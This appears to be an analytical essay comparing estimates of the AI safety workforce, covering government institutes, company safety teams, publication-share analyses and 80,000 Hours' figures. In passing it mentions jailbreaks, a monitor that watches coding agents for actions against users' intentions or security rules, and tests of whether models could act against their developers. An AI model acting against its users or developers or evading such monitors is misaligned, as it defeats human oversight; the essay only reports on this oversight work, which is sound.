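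The narrowest of these is the closest to AI safety as most estimators define it. According to *European Union, AI Office*, a page on 80,000 Hours' job board, the safety unit aims to prevent large-scale risks from the most advanced models, but it also enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Those rules have several purposes. Politis explains that companies whose models may pose systemic risks must deal with dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, while every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The compliance unit's work is probably further from catastrophic risk, since the Act also covers matters such as labelling deepfakes and telling people when they are talking to a chatbot.

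The European Commission expects about 40 openings in the AI Office in 2027, mainly in the same two units and subject to the budget (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). These are probably the 38 extra people that Fortune (2026) reported in the same month. If the Commission fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 staff. The openings are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so some of the new staff will support direct work instead of doing it. AI safety specialists are one of ten kinds of technology specialist the Commission wants.

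Some people in a new office may also have done the work before. Euronews (2024) reported a plan for about 100 staff, 20 of whom would transfer from elsewhere in the Commission.

The UK's AI Security Institute appears in both of McAleese's 2025 tables, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTE. These can be added together if the rows cover different people, and the institute does have separate technical and policy teams. The total of 75 is lower than current figures. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams whose size it doesn't give. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. The two figures conflict unless the non-technical teams are very small. The newspaper may have used the technical figure for the total, and the institute is the better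 source for its own staff numbers.

The institute's remit is broader than preventing catastrophes. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote that the change reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Someone who studies AI-enabled fraud would count under a broad definition of AI safety but not under one limited to existential risk. The institute also researches alignment and the control of misaligned systems, which nearly every definition includes.

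The tally counts 10 FTE at the US equivalent, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the centre's teams as small, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the whole division "tiny". The New York Times reported that the centre would receive about $10 million in 2026. That gives a rough upper limit of 40 people, if each cost $250,000 and nothing went on computing, so 10 is possible but could easily be too low. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre. After such a move, a tally based on the centre's staff list would lose three people who might still be working on AI policy.

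| Body | 2025 tally | Figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 | More than 140 in all, with 71 in the safety and compliance units |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 technical, 25 non-technical | More than 100 technical, plus other teams |
| US centre | 10 | No headcount; budget of about $10 million |

Replacing McAleese's figure of 50 for the AI Office with 40 or 140 would change the non-technical total from 489 to 479 or 579. The official figures are about a year newer than the tally, so some of the difference must come from hiring since then.

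The 2025 table omits several government bodies. The New York Times lists seven other countries with similar institutes: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Australia's opened only in 2026, and the table includes two Chinese organisations, but it has no row for any of the other five countries. It also omits the national authorities that share enforcement of the AI Act with the AI Office. That omission is easier to justify, because the AI Office handles the rules for the most advanced models.

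Expert advisers are also hard to count. Politis reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support the AI Office. Including them would add 60 to a headcount but much less to a count of full-time equivalents, and an estimate may already include some of them through their universities.

### The Google Scholar tag

McAleese also counted Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", a label researchers choose for themselves. He found about 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, and took this as evidence that the field had grown. The increase is about 88% a year, close to the growth in the unadjusted non-technical totals.

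The tag is useful because it doesn't depend on McAleese's list of organisations, but anyone can choose it, including researchers who study how companies comply with data protection law or how public agencies buy software. Some of the 300 had probably worked on similar questions for years and added the tag once the term became common. The tag also misses most campaigners and officials, who rarely need an academic profile.

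In 2022 McAleese checked where the 45 tagged researchers worked. He found that only about eight were outside the organisations on his list, and he based the figure of 10 for "Other" on those eight. If the same share of the 300 worked outside the organisations on the 2025 list, there would be about 53, more than the table gives for the European AI Office. The share could be much larger now, since another commenter described a "gigantic" social science literature on AI governance. Checking employers and recent papers for all 300 would show how many people at universities are missing from the tally and how many use the tag for unrelated work.

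## Counting safety staff inside AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models employ some of the best-known AI safety researchers, but only a small share of the people McAleese counts as working on technical AI safety.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| Meta | no row | 5 |
| These companies together | 55 | 90 |
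| All technical workers | 277 | 604 |
| Companies' share | 20% | 15% |

The fall in the companies' share is steeper in a like-for-like comparison. The 2022 tally has an "Other" row of 80 people, and the 2025 tally has no such row. If those 80 people are excluded, the companies had 28% of the technical workers in 2022.

A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* quoted figures showing that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size. If safety staff at the three companies had only tripled, their rows would add up to 165 in 2025 instead of 85. OpenAI's safety researchers would have fallen from almost 7% of its workforce in 2021 (20 people) to 0.5% in 2025 (15 people). Either nearly all of the companies' growth was in other work, or McAleese's numbers are too low.

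### How McAleese filled in the rows

In 2022 McAleese collected the papers that DeepMind had tagged as safety research and counted their authors. OpenAI's papers had no such tag, so he sorted them by hand. For 2025, he required that a team work full-time on safety or interpretability, and gave DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example.

This rule leaves out people who work on safety for part of the week. McAleese acknowledged that a company could have many of them and that together they might add significantly to its full-time equivalents (FTE). A hundred engineers who each spent a tenth of their time on safety would add 10 FTE, two-thirds of his figure for all of OpenAI.

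One reader was surprised by how few technical safety researchers McAleese listed at Anthropic and DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people but gave no source. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating both companies because they had grown so quickly. His estimate of 30 for DeepMind was also partly a guess.

Counting authors works badly where companies discourage publication. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean autonomous systems that could do most economically valuable work. If Kokotajlo is right, an estimate based on papers would have missed some of the people working most directly on those risks.

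### OpenAI's AGI safety researchers

Kokotajlo also said that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 of them were left by August 2024. Goldman names eight who had recently left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned in May. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

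Kokotajlo's 16 is close to McAleese's 15 for 2025, but the two numbers measure different things. Kokotajlo was describing how many of an original group remained, so his figure doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired during the departures. McAleese's figure is a year newer and should include later recruits.

The original group may also have been wider than McAleese's technical category. Kokotajlo worked on governance and spoke of staff working on "issues related to AGI safety", which could include policy researchers. But his figure excludes people who worked only on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but he had worked there for about two years and was much better placed than an outsider to know who did what. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but didn't give a different number.

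One commenter on McAleese's 2022 tally reported that Leike had put the superalignment team at about 20 people, and thought that an earlier team working on scalable alignment had only 5 to 10. Another was fairly sure that far more people at OpenAI worked on near-term problems than on long-term risks. McAleese's figure of 20 for 2022 therefore probably included people outside the core long-term team.

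When OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, some members moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. A count based only on the team's name would have fallen by about 20 people, even though some of them were still doing similar work.

### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, included a survey that asked the companies directly about their safety staff. The survey asked each company to name its technical safety research teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), from longer-term research.

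Three companies completed the July 2025 survey, and only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave staff numbers. It reported three AI safety engineers and one person in product safety. The three engineers did both long-term research and practical work on jailbreaks and safety classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests or answers. The Chinese company Zhipu called the information confidential. OpenAI said it had several teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance.

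In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI named seven subteams and projects but again gave no staff numbers. Anthropic also gave no numbers but listed teams for alignment science, interpretability and safeguards, and a "frontier red team" that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams.

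In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Z.ai's answer had changed to "10+" people in a single "Safety Center". The company may not have cut its safety staff. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and improves its usefulness as well as its safety. Leaving out the post-training team could explain the whole difference, and "10+" might also mean 20.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams in 2026 but still gave no staff numbers, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank. OpenAI added an eighth entry to its list, "Preparedness", its programme for assessing severe risks. The new entry is poor evidence of hiring, because OpenAI had already published versions of its Preparedness Framework before the December survey.

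McAleese's technical table also has no row for five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades: xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Including the survey answers for xAI and Z.ai would add between 14 and 34 people, depending on which Z.ai figure is right. The other three may not add many. The institute's reviewers found little sign of serious work on catastrophic risk at any of them, although Alibaba has a safety team for its Qwen models and a wider security team.

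### The Bloomberg column

Olson reached a much higher number in a March 2026 Bloomberg column. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on the news site Mentat, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count included roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Because these figures come from a summary, they are less reliable than a count published with its sources.

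That leaves about 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together, 2.4 times the 70 in McAleese's tally. The column's figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's. OpenAI accounts for 185 of the roughly 285 extra people in the column's count at the three companies that appear in both.

Mentat notes that the column does not explain its counting method or define a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Olson calls the calculation "a rough estimate". Without a list of teams, nobody can check whether the 373 includes, for example, a lawyer who works on AI regulation or an investigator who looks for fraudulent accounts.

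The percentage also depends on how many people the companies employ in other jobs. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about the column, says that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026. With 200 safety staff throughout, the share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. But many of the planned hires were in sales, and hiring salespeople does not reduce the amount of safety research. Comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of researchers who improve AI capabilities would be more informative.

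Olson also compares shares of spending. A share of employees cannot measure these either, because two teams of the same size can differ greatly in their salaries and in the computing power they have for experiments.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, whose task was to make sure that the company's work benefited humanity, had seven people when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. Intelligibberish presents the team as a sign of how few people worked on safety, but it was only one small group, and OpenAI had named seven other areas of technical safety work two months earlier. The team's members also moved to other jobs at OpenAI, so an estimator would need to know what those jobs were before subtracting them from a count of safety staff.

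### Why OpenAI can be 15 or 200

McAleese's figure of 15 and the column's figure of 200 are only six months apart, and hiring explains very little of the difference. OpenAI's workforce grew by about half, from the reader's figure of 3,000 to the 4,500 reported in March 2026. The same growth would have taken 15 safety researchers to about 23. McAleese's separate non-technical table lists another 10 people at OpenAI. After accounting for hiring and these 10 people, about 167 remain unexplained.

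Most of the differences between the counts probably come from different definitions of a safety team. The table below compares three counts whose counting rules are at least partly stated. It omits the Bloomberg column, whose rule is unknown.

| Kind of work | McAleese's technical rows | Kokotajlo's 30 | Future of Life Institute survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
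| Interpretability | Yes | Probably, if aimed at AGI | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, for full-time research teams | Unclear | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Research, but probably few product engineers | No, if only for current models | Yes, labelled as product safety |
| Security of models and computers | Mostly no | Probably not | Not requested, though Meta named such a team |
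| Trust and safety | No | No | Not requested |
| Policy | In a separate table | Possibly | No |

People who work on alignment and interpretability are the easiest to classify, and any reasonable count of safety staff would include them. People who work on evaluations are nearly as easy to classify when their team mainly tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could act against its developers' wishes. But companies also test whether their models write good code and give accurate answers, and the same engineers may build the tools for both kinds of test.

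Including staff who work on misuse safeguards could add many more people. They train and maintain the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and deal with users whom the classifiers wrongly block. A researcher who publishes a new defence against jailbreaks is likely to appear in McAleese's count, while an engineer who maintains that defence in ChatGPT may never write a paper. Both reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the defence stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon, but the engineer may also spend much of their time on less serious harms, such as abusive language.

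Long-term research also contributes to product safety, which makes the two hard to separate. Goldman notes that some of the most effective methods for controlling today's language models came from researchers working on AGI safety. Someone who moves from developing such a method to applying it in a product might leave Kokotajlo's count but stay in a broader one.

Most security jobs at AI companies involve protecting the company's computers, as they would at a bank, but some are much closer to AI safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff when an agent may be acting against a user's intentions or the company's security rules. Researchers who study how to control untrustworthy models would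 consider this part of their field, but the people who operate the monitor could just as well work in a security department.

Trust and safety teams enforce a company's rules on how people may use its products. They investigate fraud, influence campaigns and other abuse, and ban the accounts responsible. Large consumer companies need these teams whether or not they worry about advanced AI, so estimates limited to existential risk should leave most of their members out. But a journalist asking who keeps a chatbot safe for the public has good reason to include them.

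Policy staff are also hard to classify from job titles. One person may write the rules for when a company must stop deploying a dangerous model, while another lobbies against a safety law. Goldman reports that Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. A count of everyone in the policy department would include people Kokotajlo thought were working against safety.

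Even under McAleese's rule, 15 looks too low for OpenAI, because it would mean about two people for each of the seven subteams and projects that the company listed in December 2025. Five to 10 people each would make 35 to 70, though some researchers may work on more than one project. That range is a guess, but it fits Kokotajlo's estimate of about 30 before the departures and allows for some growth since. Dividing 200 people among the seven would give almost 29 each, which suggests that the 200 includes many people in product safety or other departments.

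One commenter on LessWrong put the relevant number at effectively zero because they thought no AI company was doing safety work that could prevent human extinction. Few estimators would go that far, but decisions about whose work is relevant can also depend on whether that work is likely to succeed. McAleese counted people by the aim of their research and did not judge its chances of success.

### What the larger figures do to the 2025 total

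The table below replaces McAleese's company rows with other figures to show how much these choices matter. The second row uses a reader's figure for DeepMind and 50 people for OpenAI, near the middle of the 35 to 70 range. The third changes only OpenAI, and the last uses the column's full 373 for four companies, including xAI. The company figures also include McAleese's figure of five people at Meta.

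| Company figures | Companies | Technical total | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the tally | 90 | 604 | 15% |
| DeepMind 40, OpenAI 50 | 135 | 649 | 21% |
| OpenAI 200 | 275 | 789 | 35% |
| 373 at four companies | 378 | 892 | 42% |

Adding the roughly 500 non-technical workers raises the last total to about 1,390, compared with 1,100 in the original tally. If the 373 already includes policy staff, this total counts up to 20 people at OpenAI and DeepMind twice, and the corrected figure could be as low as about 1,370. Even the largest company figures increase the estimate for the whole field by only about a quarter. They change the field's estimated make-up much more, because the leading companies would employ over two-fifths of the people in the technical total.

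That share is probably too high, because the definition of safety work is broad and unknown for the companies but narrower for everyone else. A consistently broad count would also include university researchers who work on robustness, as well as trust and safety staff at companies that build products with other firms' models. The 21% in the second row is based on partly guessed numbers, but the definition behind it is roughly the same throughout.

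Mixing the sources would also distort the growth rate. An increase from 277 technical workers in 2022 to 892 in 2025 would be growth of 48% a year, compared with 30% using McAleese's own totals. Much of the difference would come from adding people in jobs that he did not count in 2022. Measuring growth would require applying the broader definition to the companies as they were in 2022, which nobody seems to have done.

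### How much of the companies' research is about safety

One analyst looked at what the companies publish instead of relying on job titles or team boundaries. The analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index since 2023. The analyst then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to estimate, from each title, the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend of connected straight lines for each company.

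The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it equal with OpenAI. The ranking is uncertain because the companies' 90% intervals overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change the share in a typical year by 17 percentage points.

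Titles also give a language model little information. Silva's study of conference papers and Roytburg and Miller's both supplied abstracts as well, and Silva's two models still often classified borderline cases differently. Rounding loses more information, because it counts a title fully at a 51% probability of being about safety and not at all at 49%.

Anthropic's decline may come partly from missing data. A commenter pointed out, with 15 examples, that the company publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the analyst had not searched. For example, if Anthropic's main blog had 20 posts in a year and eight were about safety, adding ten safety posts from the alignment blog would raise the safety share from 40% to 60%. The analyst agreed to include the alignment blog in a new version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had started its own alignment blog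 in December, so future counts that use only its main site will also miss safety posts.

Another commenter's more basic objection was that AI companies publish very little of the research that improves their best language models, so nobody outside can calculate what share of the work on those models is about safety. For example, a company might have 100 researchers, 10 of them working on safety, who each write one paper a year. If it releases all the safety papers but only a fifth of the others, 10 of its 28 publications, or 36%, will be about safety. DeepMind, however, publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

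If a company stops publishing capabilities papers, the safety share of its publications rises even if no one changes jobs, so a change in secrecy can look like a change in research priorities. The analyst suggested using preprints in a future version and weighting each by its number of authors or some other measure of effort. The weighting would count a large project more than a short blog post, but neither change would count unpublished capabilities research.

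The trends also run opposite to McAleese's counts, in which OpenAI fell from 20 safety researchers to 15 and Anthropic rose from 15 to 40. Anthropic's results are easy to reconcile, since a company can hire more safety researchers while the rest of its research grows even faster. OpenAI's are harder to explain, because its safety share of publications rose while its total workforce grew about tenfold and its safety staff supposedly shrank. OpenAI could have become more secretive about its other research. An undercount in McAleese's 2025 row would also explain the mismatch, and is likely given the list of teams that OpenAI provided in the survey.

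## The 80,000 Hours figures: 300, 400 and "a few thousand"

Staff pages miss many academics, and AI companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so no single method covers the whole field well. 80,000 Hours wants one figure for people choosing a career, and has relied on other people's data and its own judgement to estimate it.

### The first figure

Hilton spent three or four hours producing the August 2022 figure of 300 people, which appeared in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. For each organisation in the AI Watch database, Hilton guessed what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. This involved judging, for instance, whether a group's research agenda seemed to be specifically about AI safety. The 90% interval ran from about 100 to about 1,500 people.

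One reader asked how there could be only 300 people when AI had been at the top of effective altruists' agenda for most of a decade. Another had met so many effective altruists who focused on AI that the number seemed surprisingly low. Hilton replied that the definition was strict. It left out the time Hilton had spent writing the profile, everyone else's work at 80,000 Hours, and people who were still training. Hilton wasn't sure whether an AI safety organisation's operations staff should count, but thought such questions mattered much less than the errors in the data.

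Hilton also thought that 300 was a lot for a small movement. Hilton estimated that there were up to 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future. The 300 would be 15% to 30% of that smaller group. However, the 2021 survey figure that McAleese collected, 450 effective altruists working on AI safety, is 50% higher than Hilton's worldwide total. Support staff in the survey and gaps in AI Watch may explain the difference.

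### The revision to 400

On 19 December 2022, after about two days of work, Hilton replaced the 300 with 400 and gave a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The new estimate was in full-time equivalents (FTE) and had written inclusion rules. Hilton excluded trainees, engineers whose systems mainly served other purposes, indirect work on other harms from AI, and work on neighbouring problems, such as preventing war between great powers, improving how institutions make decisions, or building the effective altruism movement.

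Hilton then estimated the number of people in three ways. For the first estimate, Hilton went through the organisations in AI Watch again and checked how many staff and researchers the database listed for each. For the second, Hilton split the organisations on Leech's list into technical and governance work, adjusted Leech's estimate of the relevant share of academic computer science to fit the rules above, and added an estimate for other academic fields. For the third, Hilton used McAleese's tally with only small changes to how it categorised organisations. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

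| Source | Technical | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

To combine them, Hilton took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

Governance: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

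These add up to 419, of which 74% is technical work. Hilton rounded them to 400 people, with about three quarters doing technical research.

A geometric mean suits estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because one high number raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. Doubling one of the three numbers raises the result by only 26%. For the same reason, a mistake in one number has a limited effect. Hilton's version of McAleese's tally probably still included most of the trainees whom the rules exclude, but if they made up 40 FTE, removing them would lower the final total by only about 16.

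Changing the method or leaving out a source has a larger effect:

| Calculation | Technical | Governance | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all three | 312 | 107 | 420 |
| Ordinary average of all three | 348 | 111 | 460 |
| Geometric mean without Leech | 229 | 111 | 340 |
| Geometric mean without AI Watch | 394 | 90 | 480 |
| Geometric mean without McAleese | 337 | 123 | 460 |

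Leaving out Leech's estimate changes the total most because it is the only one meant to include academics whose work is relevant but who don't belong to the AI safety community. The best single estimate is closer to 680 than to 420 if those academics should count, and closer to 350 if they shouldn't. The geometric mean falls between the totals for these two definitions.

### Three estimates that share their sources

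The totals from AI Watch and McAleese differ by only one person, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Part of the match is luck, because AI Watch lists almost twice as many people in governance and many fewer in technical research. The two sources also cover many of the same organisations. Leech's list includes several of them too, such as MIRI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, so a group that nobody in the AI safety community had heard of would probably be missing from all three.

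Hilton also decided whose work was relevant for all three estimates. If Hilton defined governance too strictly, every governance figure in the table would be too low, and averaging would not correct the error. If the errors in each pair of estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the three together provide about as much information as 1.5 independent estimates.

The published interval seems to allow for some correlation between the errors in the three sources. Hilton combined the ranges by assuming that the distributions were approximately lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, adding the technical and governance bounds gives about 230 to 760 if the errors are independent, and about 150 to 1,150 if they always rise and fall together. Hilton's interval of 200 to 1,000 is between the two.

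Hilton meant the interval to cover different reasonable definitions of direct work as well as errors in the data. Two people could therefore agree on who works at every organisation but give estimates of 250 and 900 because they define direct work differently.

### Why the step from 300 to 400 was not growth

Hilton said the later figure was "a (hopefully!) improved estimate" and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. The two figures were less than four months apart, so if the difference were growth, the field would have been expanding by about 150% a year.

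The numbers fit that explanation. Hilton's first estimate had about 200 technical and 100 governance workers. The second look at AI Watch gave 196 and 151, so the extra time spent on the same database added about 50 people, all in governance. Combining this with McAleese's tally gives about 340. Adding the adapted version of Leech's model raises the total to 419, so about two thirds of the increase from 300 comes from a model Leech published in 2020.

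80,000 Hours still uses the old figure of 300. Its profile of power-seeking AI gives that as its estimate for 2022, compares it with the 1,100 in McAleese's 2025 tally, and concludes that the number "has clearly grown a lot". Growth from 300 to 1,100 in three years would be 54% a year, or 40% if it started from the revised figure of 400. The field did grow quickly, but neither rate measures its growth properly, because the 2025 tally covers more kinds of work than Hilton's rules allowed.

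### People in complementary roles

Hilton also estimated that 770 FTE worked in complementary roles, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. For the organisations in AI Watch that had enough data, Hilton divided the number of researchers in 2022 by the number of staff and then averaged these ratios. If r is the average share of staff who are researchers and D is the number of direct workers, the number of support staff is roughly

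D × (1/r − 1)

With 419 direct workers, 770 support staff implies that r, the share of staff who do direct work, is about 35%. In 2017 Wiblin guessed that half the staff of a research organisation did other jobs, which would give 419 support staff instead. The number falls to 180 if r is 70% and rises to 1,257 if r is 25%. This sensitivity to r helps explain why the interval runs from almost nobody to more than 2,000 people.

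Two features of the method could make 770 too high. First, it averages the organisations' ratios, so a two-person organisation counts as much as a large one. Suppose one group has two staff, including one researcher, and another has 50, including 40 researchers. The average share of researchers is 65%, which implies 0.54 support staff for each researcher, but the two groups together have only 0.27. The method could also count some people twice. Hilton's direct workers include engineers and policy advocates, who would also be counted as support staff if AI Watch did not label them as researchers.

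Spending gives a rough check on the total. According to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. That is $119,000 for each of 419 direct workers, but only $42,000 per person if another 770 people worked in support. Spending had probably risen by 2022, and the $50 million may not include safety teams' salaries at AI companies. Even so, $42,000 is low enough to suggest there were fewer than 770 support staff.

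The 2022 estimates of direct and complementary workers add up to 1,189, which is more than the 1,100 in McAleese's 2025 tally. Anyone who compared these totals would mistakenly conclude that the field had shrunk.

### How much precision a career adviser needs

Hilton stopped after two days, partly because the estimate of 300 had taken only a few hours and the conclusion was still that very few people worked on the problem. More time would not have fixed the gaps in the underlying data or removed the judgement calls about who counts. Hilton thought those judgement calls were the hardest part of the uncertainty to reduce.

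Under the 80,000 Hours scoring rubric, raising the estimate from 300 people to 400 lowers the neglectedness score by only a quarter of a point. Raising it from 400 to 3,000, one reading of "a few thousand", lowers the score by another 1.75 points. For someone choosing a career, the definition therefore matters about seven times as much as the two days of extra work did.

A reader called Sanjay pointed out that the profile gave no idea whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 people to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered almost three years later that a few thousand FTE seemed like the minimum, judging by past technical projects. The newest 80,000 Hours figure is about that large, but it also includes people who work on policy and on several risks, so it does not show that the field has reached McAleese's minimum.

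Other readers questioned whether to count direct workers at all. The commenter who had objected that many uncounted researchers do technically indistinguishable work added that nobody knows which research will reduce existential risk most. The agreement that does exist may come partly from the habits of a small, inward-looking community. If so, Hilton's rules sort people by what they are trying to do, which may be only loosely related to how much they help.

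A commenter on the August profile argued that some direct work could even make things worse. Research that makes AI systems easier to understand or more reliable also makes them easier to sell, so companies may deploy powerful systems sooner. Hilton agreed that people should worry about this but doubted that the world would be safer without such research. The count includes these researchers whatever effect their work has, because it is based on the work's purpose.

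Hilton's approach is defensible for scoring neglectedness, since 80,000 Hours allows for indirect help in another part of its framework. It works less well for estimating how many people have the skills to do safety research. The figure of 400 leaves out most researchers who work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems, and they would be an obvious group to recruit from.

### "A few thousand"

80,000 Hours thinks McAleese's 1,100 might be too low because the tally only includes organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. But in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese said the tally included organisations that focused on AGI safety or contributed significantly to it, through research or through work such as governance and advocacy. The tally also lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, whose work is much broader. The figure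 is still probably too low, given how many omissions McAleese's readers pointed out.

The larger figure also has a wider scope, covering people who work on "major AI risks", and 80,000 Hours notes that not all of them focus on power-seeking AI. *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an 80,000 Hours article, repeats the estimate and describes the risks in more detail. They include losing control of AI systems, small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own, and war between great powers.

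The wider scope probably explains little of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand. 80,000 Hours says in its career guide that only tens of people focus directly on stopping the use of AI to concentrate power, and only a handful work on how to treat digital minds.

Counting people instead of FTE could explain more of the difference. 1,100 FTE would be about 1,900 people at the ratio of people to FTE in Leech's 2022 guess. Researchers the tally missed could bring the total to "a few thousand", but 80,000 Hours has not published a calculation for that figure.

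80,000 Hours does give sources for its comparison with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity that it says has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. One database gives 4,459 and another gives 3,000, while the charity itself reports more than 1,000 scientists. Qureshi's article adds that the World Health Organization employs over 8,000 people. These comparisons slightly overstate the gap, since an employer's total includes accountants and fundraisers, whom a count of direct workers would leave out. But there are many other environmental organisations, so the claim that far more people work on the environment than on AI risk does not depend on the exact figures.

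### Two figures at the same time

The 80,000 Hours career guide gives a much lower figure of around 1,000 people doing research into AI alignment and control, which comes from McAleese's tally. 80,000 Hours describes all 1,100 people in the tally as researchers, but the 500 non-technical FTE include campaigners and government officials. Only the 600 technical FTE reasonably match alignment and control research, and some of those work on the security of ordinary AI systems. 80,000 Hours therefore treats 1,100 as roughly right for a narrow category in the guide, even though its profile treats the same number as too low for a broad one.

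Both can be true if the tally missed enough people, and a spending chart in the career guide gives some reason to think it did. The chart shows annual spending on AI alignment and control of about $1 billion, which is $1 million each for 1,000 people or about $333,000 each for 3,000. The lower figure is a more ordinary cost for a researcher with access to computing power. This is weak evidence, because 80,000 Hours deliberately used a high estimate of spending and says the true amount could be much lower.

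The guide also tells readers that they could be among the first 10,000 people to work on the risks from AI if they switch careers. This claim is consistent with both figures and probably less likely to be wrong than either.

A better estimate may already exist. When a reader asked how many people work on each kind of risk, Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer work from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events), but that it had not been published. He hoped better public work would follow. His own view that thousands of people work on misalignment came from knowing the organisations in the field, so it is an informed guess much like the one in the profile.

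Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. In spring 2026, a writer on the field's hiring needs still considered Hilton's post the latest high-quality estimate, though it was more than three years old.

### Research fellows under Hilton's rules

Trainees are now the largest group whose status is unclear. Between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellows were expected to finish AI safety training programmes in 2026, five or six times as many as Hilton counted in the whole field.

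Hilton's rules separate training from direct work, but many fellows do both. Someone who spends a programme repeating published experiments to learn the methods would not count. But a fellow who runs new experiments with a mentor and publishes the results does much the same work as a junior employee at a safety organisation, so it would be odd to count the employee's three months and ignore the fellow's. The same applies to a governance fellow who spends the programme writing advice for a government on safety rules. Fellows who learn to run programmes or manage organisations would belong with complementary roles, as would the programmes' own staff.

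The number of FTE depends on how long the fellowships last and how much of the time goes into new research:

| Share of time spent on direct work | Three-month fellowships | Six-month fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 250–313 | 500–625 |
| All | 500–625 | 1,000–1,250 |

Half seems a reasonable guess for a programme built around a research project. With three-month fellowships, that would add 250 to 313 FTE, or about a quarter of McAleese's 2025 total. Some fellows may already be counted in that total.

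What fellows do after their fellowships matters more for the size of the field. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of all the 2026 fellows did so, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in one year. The growth rates that fit McAleese's tallies imply only about 320 to 485 additional FTE a year.

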